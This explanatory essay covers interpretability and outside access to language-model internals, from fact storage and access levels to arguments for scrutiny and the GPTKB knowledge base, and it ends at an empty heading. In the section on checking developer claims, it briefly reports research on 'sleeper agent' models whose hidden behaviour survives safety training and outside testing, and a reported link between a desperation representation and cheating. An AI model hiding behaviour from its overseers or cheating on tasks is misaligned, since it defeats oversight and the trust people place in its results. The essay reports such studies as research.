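# Public explanation of, and open access to, what large language models know

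## What is inside a language model, and what makes it opaque?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time, until the reply is complete. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights or parameters, so that its predictions fit an enormous body of text. These numbers come to hold a great deal of information about the world, such as capitals, drug doses, the plots of novels and who married whom. The company behind a closed model keeps the numbers private and lets outsiders use the model only through a chat window or a paid interface, while anyone may download the numbers of an open-weight model. Even people who have the numbers cannot simply read them to find out what the model has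 learned.

Access, which is permission to look at a model's internals, is separate from explanation, which is an account of those internals that a person can understand. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and still find nothing intelligible in them. A company can also publish a readable account of its own model without giving outsiders the access they need to check it.

### One prompt, step by step

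*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to teach laypeople how language models work. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads, which are often whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and another model would split it differently.

For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. Each layer does two jobs. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never later ones), so that the list at "of" can pick up something from "Colosseum". A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

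new list = old list + attention result + feed-forward result

The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. "Rome" has the highest probability. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

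The weights are the numbers the model uses to carry out all these steps. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward. Activations last only as long as the run. When the same model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the weights are unchanged, but the activations differ and "Paris" gets the highest probability. Neither prompt names the city, so the link between monument and city has to come from the weights.

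### Where the knowledge sits

A single weight in a language model is too small to hold a fact. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that models in the GPT family, when trained on random data that offers nothing to generalise from, store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. Picking one letter out of 26 takes 4.7 bits, so the average weight has room for less than a letter. At 3.6 bits each, eight billion weights would together hold 3.6 gigabytes, if the rate holds for models larger than the 1.5 billion weights at which those experiments stopped.

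A language model seems to need several layers to recall a single fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They chose a set of layers to keep, and in the other layers they replaced the activations at Merkel's name with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the replaced layers. Over 2,000 facts per model, the shortest sets their search found averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, counting the initial lookup as a step. For roughly 80 percent of facts, the search also found a second set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the model ever uses this second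 set when its activations are left alone.

The format of a question also affects which components a model uses to recall a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the small set of components that a model needs to recall one fact in one question format. In a test on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. A model can apparently lose the ability to recall a fact when asked an open question but still choose it correctly in a multiple-choice question.

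However, there is evidence that some single neurons react to one person or place. A neuron here is one unit of the feed-forward step, which detects a pattern and writes a response. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for such neurons and found one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, neuron 10941 in layer 2. Reversing its effect cut the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. The method worked for 131 of 200 well-known people and places, and much less clearly in the six other models tested.

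I would not read this as one neuron storing Obama's biography, and neither do they: they call these neurons access points.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) supports that reading. It re-examines neurons that earlier work had labelled "knowledge neurons" and finds that mostly the same few are active whatever the fact. In a test of only 20 prompts, switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, which is hard to explain if they store the facts. Present evidence suggests that a single neuron can sometimes control access to a body of facts, but that the facts themselves depend on many weights in several layers.

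A reader learns nothing from a list of weights, because the numbers carry no labels and what each one does depends on the input and on all the others. There are also too many to read, and reading out the 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years.

### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see into a machine-learning system. An organisation may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to read code and mathematics, and the scale and form of the computation may make it unreadable even to experts. Burrell was writing about spam filters and handwriting recognition, but her distinction also applies well to language models, partly because it shows that any one remedy achieves little.

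Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so they are no longer secret. A reader without technical training still cannot do anything with the file, and a specialist still faces 405 billion unlabelled numbers. Cost is another barrier, though it is not on Burrell's list. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the graphics processors needed to run the model at $200,000 or more, at 2025 prices.

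Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model whose provider releases its internal states, so even a researcher with twenty years' experience gets the same chat window as everyone else. An open model's internal states are available, but the model is so large that the same researcher needs something like the Merkel experiment to trace a single fact.

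Even when researchers can interpret part of a model's computation, as they did with the Obama neuron, other people may be unable to check or understand it. If Qwen2.5-7B had been a closed model, Yona and colleagues could not have looked for that neuron, and nobody outside the company could have checked a claim to have found it. The description "neuron 10941 in layer 2" also means nothing to a person who has never heard of layers.

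### The ladder of access

There are several levels of access between a chat window and full disclosure. It helps to put them in order, although providers sometimes skip levels.

The chat window is the lowest level of access to a language model. A user with only this access can still show that a system is able to do a given task, since one success is enough. For example, whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it.

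The output probabilities are one level up. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and the probabilities show whether the model rates "leaves" as more likely than "water". A chat reply shows only the word the model produced, which may well be neither. Asking the model in the chat how confident it is does not help much, because it cannot directly access its output probabilities. The figure it gives may differ from them, which matters for a medical diagnosis.

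Probabilities also reveal more than one might expect. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed image-reading models pictures of simple solids and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property from a list of numbers. Given only the scores for "yes" and "no", a probe on one of the models named the object's colour barely better than chance. Given the thirty to forty highest scores, it was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when given the model's activations. The scores also revealed details that the question did not mention, such as size and material.

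The raw chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Companies may show, summarise or hide it. When a model is asked for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis, the raw text shows whether it wrote "Egypt" before answering "Cairo", which the answer and its probability do not reveal. The text cannot establish whether the written steps are faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computed. Even so, writing out the reasoning can affect the answer. Elhelo and colleagues found that it largely restored the accuracy a model had lost when they switched off the components for one question format, apparently by drawing on components tied to other formats.

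An outsider with access to the activations can test what other information the model encoded. In the sphere experiment, a probe on the activations estimated the number of other objects in the picture with an average error of 0.60, compared with a baseline of 2.00. The error was about 1.55 when the estimate used the twenty scores that several commercial interfaces return, and 0.84 when it used several hundred scores. The boundary between these two rungs therefore depends partly on how many scores a provider releases. Evaluators use "white-box" for access to activations or any higher rung, and "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs only.

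Someone who holds a model's weights can be sure of studying the same model each time, because a downloaded copy does not change unless its owner changes it. Activations sent from a company's server come from whatever version the server is running that day. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which performance shifted by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

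Only a fully open model comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to study when a model learned something, which the finished weights do not record. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3, a fully open model. In 47.9 percent of the cases they could test, the model could already retrieve a fact in one question format and could generally handle questions in a second format, but still failed to retrieve that fact in the second format.

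### Three meanings of "knows"

People who argue about what a model knows are often talking about different things. They may mean what it will say, what someone can read from its activations, or what it uses to produce an answer.

The first two can diverge widely, as a question about a bus shows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and in 1,000 sampled answers it never produced the best answer, "Volvo Buses". The paper measured knowledge by pairing every correct candidate answer with every wrong one and counting how often the correct one scored higher. For this question, two correct and four wrong candidates made eight pairs. The model's output probabilities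 ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, while a probe on its activations did so in all eight.

Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best score based on output by 40 percent on average, though the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. All three models had between seven and nine billion weights, so the figure may not hold for the much larger systems people use today. Other papers report a similar pattern. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe was right about 97 percent of the time on yes/no questions about cause and effect, while the model's own answers were right about half the time. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 74 percent of the trials the model got wrong.

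None of this shows that the model uses the information, because a probe is a separate classifier and can pick up something that plays no part in the answer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing or replacing it and watching the output. Earlier researchers did so, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, and found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the model depends on it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that a probe can read the count accurately from final-layer activations, although swapping them no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping activations flips the prediction even though probes recover little about the count. The Volvo probe shows that the right answer could be read from Gemma's activations, but leaves open whether that information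 influenced the output.

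## Why should outsiders be able to look inside?

People give four main reasons for letting outsiders examine a language model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. Scientists need results that others can repeat. The public needs some check on what developers say about their own models. Society may cope better with language models if many people understand them. Finally, people may be owed an explanation when a system is used to make decisions about them. These reasons justify different amounts of access, and the last mostly justifies providing explanations.

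### Science that others can repeat

Few would dispute that other researchers should be able to replicate a finding about a language model and explain what produced it. Michaelov and colleagues argue on scientific grounds that closed models seldom allow either, so researchers should use open-weight models whenever they can. They attribute the difficulty to three problems with closed models.

A closed model can change while its name stays the same. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could move from one to the next. Old versions can also become unavailable. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that scored so differently on prime numbers are no longer available, so nobody can rerun that test or any other study of them. A provider could fix this by letting users pick an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving users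 grounds to believe it had done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this.

The credit assignment problem comes from the software around the model. A chat product may add hidden instructions before the user's question, filter the reply, search the web or pass sums to a calculator. If the product gets a sum right, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model did the arithmetic. Users have no reliable way around this, but a provider could offer access to the model without the added software, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3.

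The information restriction problem is that a fully closed model returns only text. Linguists who want to know whether a model has learned a rule of grammar compare the probability it gives a correct sentence with the probability it gives a nearly identical incorrect one. If they can see only text, they have to ask the model which sentence is grammatical. That is a different task, and it favours models that are larger or have had more fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Closed models often have both advantages, so asking them may overstate how much grammar they know.

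Michaelov and colleagues then ask which kinds of research each sort of model can support:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, after fixing versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, after fixing versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
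| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, after fixing all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes |

The entry in the last row is "sometimes" because some questions about mechanism are also questions about training, which researchers cannot answer from the weights alone. To find out whether a model's habit was an accident of one training run, a researcher may need several runs with different random starting points, and few developers publish these.

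For some research, the closed product is the better choice. Someone studying whether chatbots give sexist answers, or how they change people's opinions, should normally test the systems people use, even if researchers can't look inside them.

Researchers often pick closed models because they perform best. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a claim of better performance needs evidence that changing versions and hidden components have not distorted the results. This is a fair answer to someone choosing a model by its performance ranking, but it does not help a researcher who suspects that a large closed model works differently inside from a smaller open one, since studying the open one cannot settle the matter. Researchers therefore have a good scientific reason to choose open models, but that reason alone does not oblige a company to open a closed one.

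### Checking what developers claim

Some claims are about a specific closed model, and studying a different model cannot confirm them. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal representations of emotions such as fear and desperation, and that these affect its behavior. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because they do not have access to its internals.

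Findings about what a model knows influence whether customers and regulators trust it. A company's finding about its own model deserves full confidence only after someone without a stake in the result has repeated it, which requires access to the model's internals. Some people outside the company should therefore have that access.

Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, points out that Anthropic's page about the emotion research has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller worries about the company's emphasis, tone and choice of what to study, but does not accuse it of making anything up. Moller also discusses Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survives ordinary safety training. The company first showed that testing from outside can miss such behaviour, and then presented probes that detect it from inside. Both results may be correct,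 but together they make whoever has access to a model's internals look indispensable. Moller also has something to promote, since the essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a new publication on the topic.

Outsiders have partial substitutes for looking inside a model. They can try the same method on an open-weight model, and if they find similar representations there, the method becomes more credible, but they still haven't examined Claude itself. They can also test predictions. If a company reported that a representation of desperation made its model cheat, then prompts describing desperate situations ought to produce more cheating. But the company may have changed the model since, or a filter may hide the effect, so a failed test would prove little.

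An unrepeated finding may still be true. It has the same standing as a single laboratory's report on its own product in any other field, which is a reason to take it seriously but not yet rely on it. Advocates of white-box audits make much the same argument.

### Spreading understanding

In *Resilience and Interpretability*, David Bau (2024), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, uses a night in a Zurich hotel to argue for wider access. He was stranded in the city in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. By his account, the hotel's management system was down, but the staff opened rooms with a master key, tracked them on paper and took payments on a separate card machine. They could not do anything about the lights, which came on every hour through the night, or the heating, which went off. The front desk staff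 said they did not understand what the system was doing, had no way to control the electricity and were not allowed to cut it.

Bau argues that AI systems will fail in ways nobody has foreseen, so testing for foreseeable failures is not enough. People can recover from a surprise when they understand what the system was doing, can take over from it and have the authority to do so. Bau calls this ability to recover resilience, and distinguishes it from reliability, which is good average performance, and robustness, which is the ability to withstand attacks that testers have thought of. With closed models, only a few companies have the understanding, control and authority that recovery requires, so Bau concludes that many more people should be able to examine and change models.

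The hotel example supports only part of this argument. The staff who allocated rooms on paper knew what the job was, but nothing suggests that they knew how the software did it. An off switch would have let Bau sleep without anyone understanding the software. Knowledge of internals helps most when switching a system off is not an acceptable fix, as in another of Bau's examples. An image generator drew only men when asked for pictures of doctors. Bau's lab took a few minutes to change the weights so that it produced a mixed group. A user without access to the weights can only reword the request each time.

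The same lab has edited language models to change their answer to which instrument Miles Davis played. Such edits may be less complete than they look, because Hochman and colleagues found a second route to a fact in most of their tests.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, faults open models as well as closed ones, because nobody can recall a model after release if people misuse it. Most academics also can't afford to run the largest open models, which are therefore effectively closed to them. Bau's preferred remedy is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that lets researchers work on a large model's internals without holding a copy.

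Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) make an economic version of the argument in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a set of recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan. They think the most valuable thing in AI will be knowledge that people do not yet have, and that extracting it will require interpretability, the study of how models work inside. They are confident that this can be done, but expect it to take years of work by many independent inventors, who need access to models' internals. They conclude that a country whose companies withhold that access will fall behind one whose companies grant it.

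Bau and colleagues' main analogy is AOL, which connected millions of Americans to the internet and was once worth $350 billion. AOL assumed it could dominate by controlling access, but it lost out to companies such as Google and Amazon, which made the contents of the web usable. Bau and colleagues think OpenAI and its rivals are repeating AOL's mistake.

The analogy with Google only partly supports the argument. Google could organise the web because other people's pages were open to it, but it kept its own ranking system secret and prospered. This history suggests that a company can benefit from building on other people's openness, which gives it no reason to open its own model. The same history may give a government a reason to want openness across the industry, and the recommendations are addressed to a government.

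Bau and colleagues have better evidence from what researchers did. By March 2025, research on how reasoning models work had centered on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's reasoning models came earlier, and Bau and colleagues considered them superior, but OpenAI gave no access to their internals. This imbalance has eased since OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models in August 2025. The episode still shows that access can determine what scientists study. But because researchers could study R1 instead, the loss to science was smaller than the loss to American leadership that Bau and colleagues had in mind.

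Most of the people making this case stand to gain from it. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, and the paper's first recommendation is sustained funding for initiatives like it. Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that audits models under contract. The fourth author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, leads a research group at MIT that works on aligning AI with human goals.

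Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) asks for fully open models, not only open weights. Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute that makes the OLMo models, and it lists studies for which it says full openness was essential:

- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses of the models, and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on.
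- Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can inflate a model's apparent progress.
- A team from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center studied how models reason about drug names, using OLMo 3 and a search engine for very large bodies of text.

The study of paraphrased test questions provides the strongest argument for open access to training data, because nobody can look for copies of test questions in data they cannot see. This argument applies to every closed model whose maker advertises benchmark scores. Access is less clearly essential for research on bias. A researcher can measure bias in a model's answers without seeing its training data, although tracing the bias to its source may require access to that data.

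Ai2 also has an interest here, since it was writing about the next phase of US AI policy and wants that policy to leave room for institutes like itself. Like Bau and colleagues, it appeals to national advantage, noting that American researchers increasingly depend on open models from abroad.

### What people are owed

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and officials used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the ratings. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

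In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from cases like this one that people have a right to explanations. Her argument is that people have a strong interest in being able to stand up for themselves in institutions they cannot avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market. That means having some say in the rules, adjusting their behaviour to meet them and contesting mistakes. They cannot do these things without explanations, and providing explanations places a tolerable burden on decision-makers.

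Evidence of a wrong is often not enough, as the case of Kyle Behm shows. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants have no such father and could not tell from a colour on a test that anyone had treated them unfairly.

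Vredenburgh argues for a modest form of explanation, in which decision-makers describe the rules in general terms, give the reasons for them and say what people usually have to do to satisfy them. They should also provide free experts, as a welfare office provides caseworkers, but they need not disclose code or a record of how the system handled one person's case. In Australia, an automated scheme spread each welfare recipient's annual income evenly over the year and so sent false debt notices to people with irregular work. After campaigners publicised the method, recipients could challenge their notices without seeing how their own debts had been calculated.

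Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from democratic principles. Lazar argues that organisations increasingly use computer systems to govern, that is, to set and enforce the rules people live under. On this account, governing is acceptable only if those in power follow proper procedures and have a right to their position, and a reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether they do. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and they owe that explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person affected.

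Lazar illustrates the need for publicity with a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, neither the passer-by nor anyone else can tell whether the order carries authority. Lazar argues that an order given in these circumstances has no authority.

Private companies can govern in this sense too. Lazar's example is GPT-4 refusing a request. The refusal may come from a moderation filter, the original training or later fine-tuning, and OpenAI's terms of service do little to clarify which. A citizen who wants to know which rule applied faces the same credit assignment problem. Even so, Lazar holds that technical explanations of inscrutable models are "not essential" to publicity. Officials can say what rules they applied, what evidence they used and who was responsible without explaining the inner workings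 of a neural network.

That answer fits language models less well. Somebody wrote down the Australian income rule, but nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model ranks job applications, so a company's summary of them is a guess about the model. Outsiders can partly test that guess from outputs alone, by changing an applicant's race and nothing else. Lazar also wants to know that a system decided for the right reasons and learned from appropriate data, which outputs alone may not show. Vredenburgh argues instead that an institution handing out serious harms or entitlements should not use a process that leaves people unable to understand how to follow the rules. On that view, the right to explanation may prevent a welfare office from using a language model, but it might not give anyone access to the model.

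Some philosophers doubt that explanation matters this much. They argue that a patient would rather have a treatment that works than one her doctor can explain. Lazar replies that patients have clinical trials, reason to trust their doctors, and interests in common with them, and that these are often missing elsewhere. For example, no trial can show whether a particular defendant would have committed a crime if a judge had released him.

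Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that it may be impossible to get the required kind of explanation from automated systems, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, conclude that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Judging by outcomes works well for unfairness to groups, which shows up in statistics, and it needs no access to internals. It is much less useful to an individual who received a wrong decision, because a single mistake doesn't show up as a statistical pattern.

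### Seeing is not governing

People who argue for openness often assume that observing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute both assumptions and list ten ways in which transparency can fall short. Publicity has little effect on people who can ignore it without consequence, and they give the trade in personal data as an example. An organisation can hide an important record among many unimportant ones. Disclosure can also leave individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and it describes a system at one moment while the system keeps changing.

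One of Ananny and Crawford's examples closely resembles the problem with language models. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say exactly where the fault was. An outsider with the same access would presumably have done no better. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the code and the people and institutions around it, instead of only looking inside.

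They are right that access is not enough, but it can still be necessary, and they accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. The photo app also dates from a time when engineers had few tools for tracing what a network had computed. Experiments like the one on Angela Merkel's name can now narrow down where a model retrieves a fact. The results are partial but better than nothing.

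Another reply draws on Ananny and Crawford's own observation that people come to understand complicated systems by handling the parts and watching what changes, as children do with construction kits. White-box access allows this, because a researcher can alter an activation and rerun the model. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to a published report, or to weights that nobody experiments on, than to the access interpretability researchers want.

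Technical work cannot answer their point about power, and Bau does not claim that it can. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* lists the science of understanding AI as one investment and a culture in which people have the right and responsibility to control AI as another. If a regulator learned exactly why a model gave dangerous medical advice but could not order a change, patients would be no safer.

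### Who would have to be let in?

The argument for spreading understanding is the only one that calls for giving access to anyone who wants it. Nobody knows in advance who will diagnose an unforeseen failure or find a new use for something inside a model, so limiting access to approved researchers would defeat the purpose. Everyone could have access without getting a copy of the model. Bau and colleagues would let people experiment on models while the companies keep the weights, whereas Ai2 publishes everything.

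If a model turns out to be dangerous, a company can stop offering it as a service but can't take back copies that people have downloaded. The dilemma between openness and safety is old. Ananny and Crawford mention that Leonardo da Vinci kept the details of a submarine secret because he feared people would use it to commit murder at the bottom of the sea.

Science requires that any competent sceptic can repeat an experiment. Not every model has to be open for this, because thousands of researchers can share a handful of good open models. Those few have to be fully open for researchers to study questions about training.

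A small number of qualified outsiders would be enough to check a developer's claims, provided that they have access to the closed model the claims are about and that the company neither picks them nor controls what they publish. If the company does either, the public has to take its word again. *Transparent to whom* argues more generally that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

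Accountability requires explanations that ordinary citizens can follow, but very few citizens need access themselves. Where secrecy has a legitimate purpose, as with military systems, Lazar would have officials explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting. Behm needed to know what the personality test was for and why an employer thought it relevant to the job. He also needed someone like his father to tell him he could object.

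## Can a model's factual knowledge be written out for anyone to browse?

Part of it can, without access to the model's internals. Since 2024, a group of researchers centred on TU Dresden, a German university, has prompted language models for all their knowledge about millions of subjects and published the answers in a database called GPTKB. The group calls this process knowledge materialisation. Anyone can look up a person, city or film on the GPTKB website and read the model's answers.

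The group asks so broadly because ordinary tests find only what somebody thought to ask about. *Epistemic Twins* (2026), which argues for the approach, says research on model internals has the same limitation, because researchers need to know what they are looking for. GPT-4o-mini, the first model the group worked through, produced 24,000 statements about people's hobbies. Wikidata, the large database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, has no category for hobbies.

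### Two rounds from Vannevar Bush

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) described the original method in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. They started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote in 1945 about linking documents together.

In round one, a prompt asks the model for all the facts it knows about Bush, as triples. It suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, because without such guidance the model gave similar numbers for everybody. It also asks for an empty list if the model does not know the subject. The first version of GPTKB had 42 entries for Bush, including these:

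| Predicate | Object | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| affiliation | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Ask about it |
| birthPlace | Everett, Massachusetts | Ask about it |
| influenced | Douglas Engelbart | Ask about him |
| born | March 11, 1890 | Store only |
| children | 3 | Store only |

A second prompt has the model pick out the named entities, such as people, organisations and works. These go into a queue, while dates and numbers stay in the database as plain values.

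Round two repeats the first prompt for everything in the queue. One entity that came up through Bush is *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report he wrote for the US government. Its GPTKB page has 12 statements, including Bush as the author, 1945 as the year and the United States Government Printing Office as the publisher. The publisher is a new name, so it joins the queue for round three. Starting from Bush, the crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it at ten steps.

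GPTKB has a second page for the same report, titled *Science, the Endless Frontier*, with a comma in place of the colon. This page has 13 statements and lists the publisher as the "U. S. Government Printing Office". The report therefore appears as two entities, each with its own version of the publisher.

Hu and colleagues cleaned up the first version after the crawl. They replaced rare predicates with common ones of similar meaning, such as "isA" with "instanceOf", which cut the number of predicates from 788,000 to 567,000. They merged the entries for two people if their birth dates matched, their names were similar and 30 percent of their triples were identical. They did not merge entries for other kinds of entity, so the river Elbe kept five, three giving its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

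Merging afterwards also cannot separate two things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0 therefore decides during the crawl whether a name refers to an existing entity, as Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) explain in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. Every entity gets an identifier and a short description. When a name comes up, the system gives the model the triple it came from and up to five similar existing entities, and the model can choose one of them, mark the name as new or answer that it is unsure. For Bush's report, the only candidate was Bush himself, so the model chose "None of above" and the report got its own entry, which can then be a candidate when a variant title turns up. The database had 365 eurozone members without this step and 30 with it, while the real number is 21.

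### Three databases and a tool

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (August 2026) | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini for sorting and merging | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

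Visitors to the first version of GPTKB could follow links from one entity to the next, download everything or run database queries. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) added a page that shows two models' statements about the same subject side by side and flags which ones a web search supports. The page covers five models and 100 subjects.

Querying a knowledge base can answer questions that a chatbot cannot. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows and got a vague reply, whereas version 1.5 of the knowledge base contains 1,200,692 people. About 31.5 percent of the nationalities recorded in the knowledge base are American, although Americans make up 4.3 percent of the world's population.

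Some counts are harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge covers more women than men, by 1.16 to 1, but only about 22 percent of the people in the database have a stated gender. The first version had 15,000 gender statements for women and 8,000 for men, although first names suggested that it included more men than women. The models may simply generate gender statements more often for women.

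People can ask GPTKB 2.0 questions in plain English, such as what Budapest is known for. They can also paste in text, and the site will link each name to an entry (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, *GPTKB 2.0*, 2026). The site's page for Vannevar Bush lists 55 statements and the eight names the crawl found for him. Clicking a name shows the options the model had when it merged that name into the entry.

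GPTKB Studio, released in November 2026, lets visitors build their own database. They choose a model, a topic, a starting point, a language and a spending limit, then watch the triples arrive and download the result. The largest example in *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) covers Germany. Starting from Berlin, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B took 6.3 days to produce 223,237 triples. Of the merges checked, 78 percent were correct, compared with 94.5 percent in GPTKB 2.0.

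### How much of it is true?

GPTKB's measured accuracy has risen sharply with each version. In an automatic check of 1,000 triples from the first version against web search results, 31 percent were rated true, 61 percent plausible and 7 percent false. In a similar check of version 1.5, 75.5 percent were rated true and 19.5 percent false. For GPTKB 2.0, 92.8 percent were rated true and 0.5 percent false, and human checkers rated 94.5 percent of a smaller sample true.

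Part of the latest rise comes from a difference in the check. The automatic judge could read a description of each subject in GPTKB 2.0, but version 1.5 had no descriptions. When Hu and colleagues withheld the descriptions, the share of statements rated true fell to 80 percent and the share rated false rose to 7.7 percent. The 80 percent figure is therefore the fairer one to compare with version 1.5's 75.5 percent. The descriptions are still useful to readers, since a statement about "Munich" is hard to judge without knowing which Munich it means.

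*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes a sister project in which models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, also starting from Bush. Saeed and Razniewski checked a random sample of GPT-5-mini's claims and found 68.4 percent supported, 1.2 percent refuted and 30.5 percent impossible to verify. The share their sources supported fell from 94 percent one link away from Bush to 56 percent six links away, while the share refuted stayed at 2 percent or below. The evidence doesn't show whether the unverifiable claims are obscure facts or plausible inventions.

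Some of the subjects in these databases are probably invented. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave three models the GPTKB prompt with 100 things that do not exist, such as the International Airport of Andorra and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. Under the prompt's instructions, the models should have returned an empty list for each. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. An entry in one of these databases therefore does not prove that its subject exists.

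### Does the crawl end, and does it repeat?

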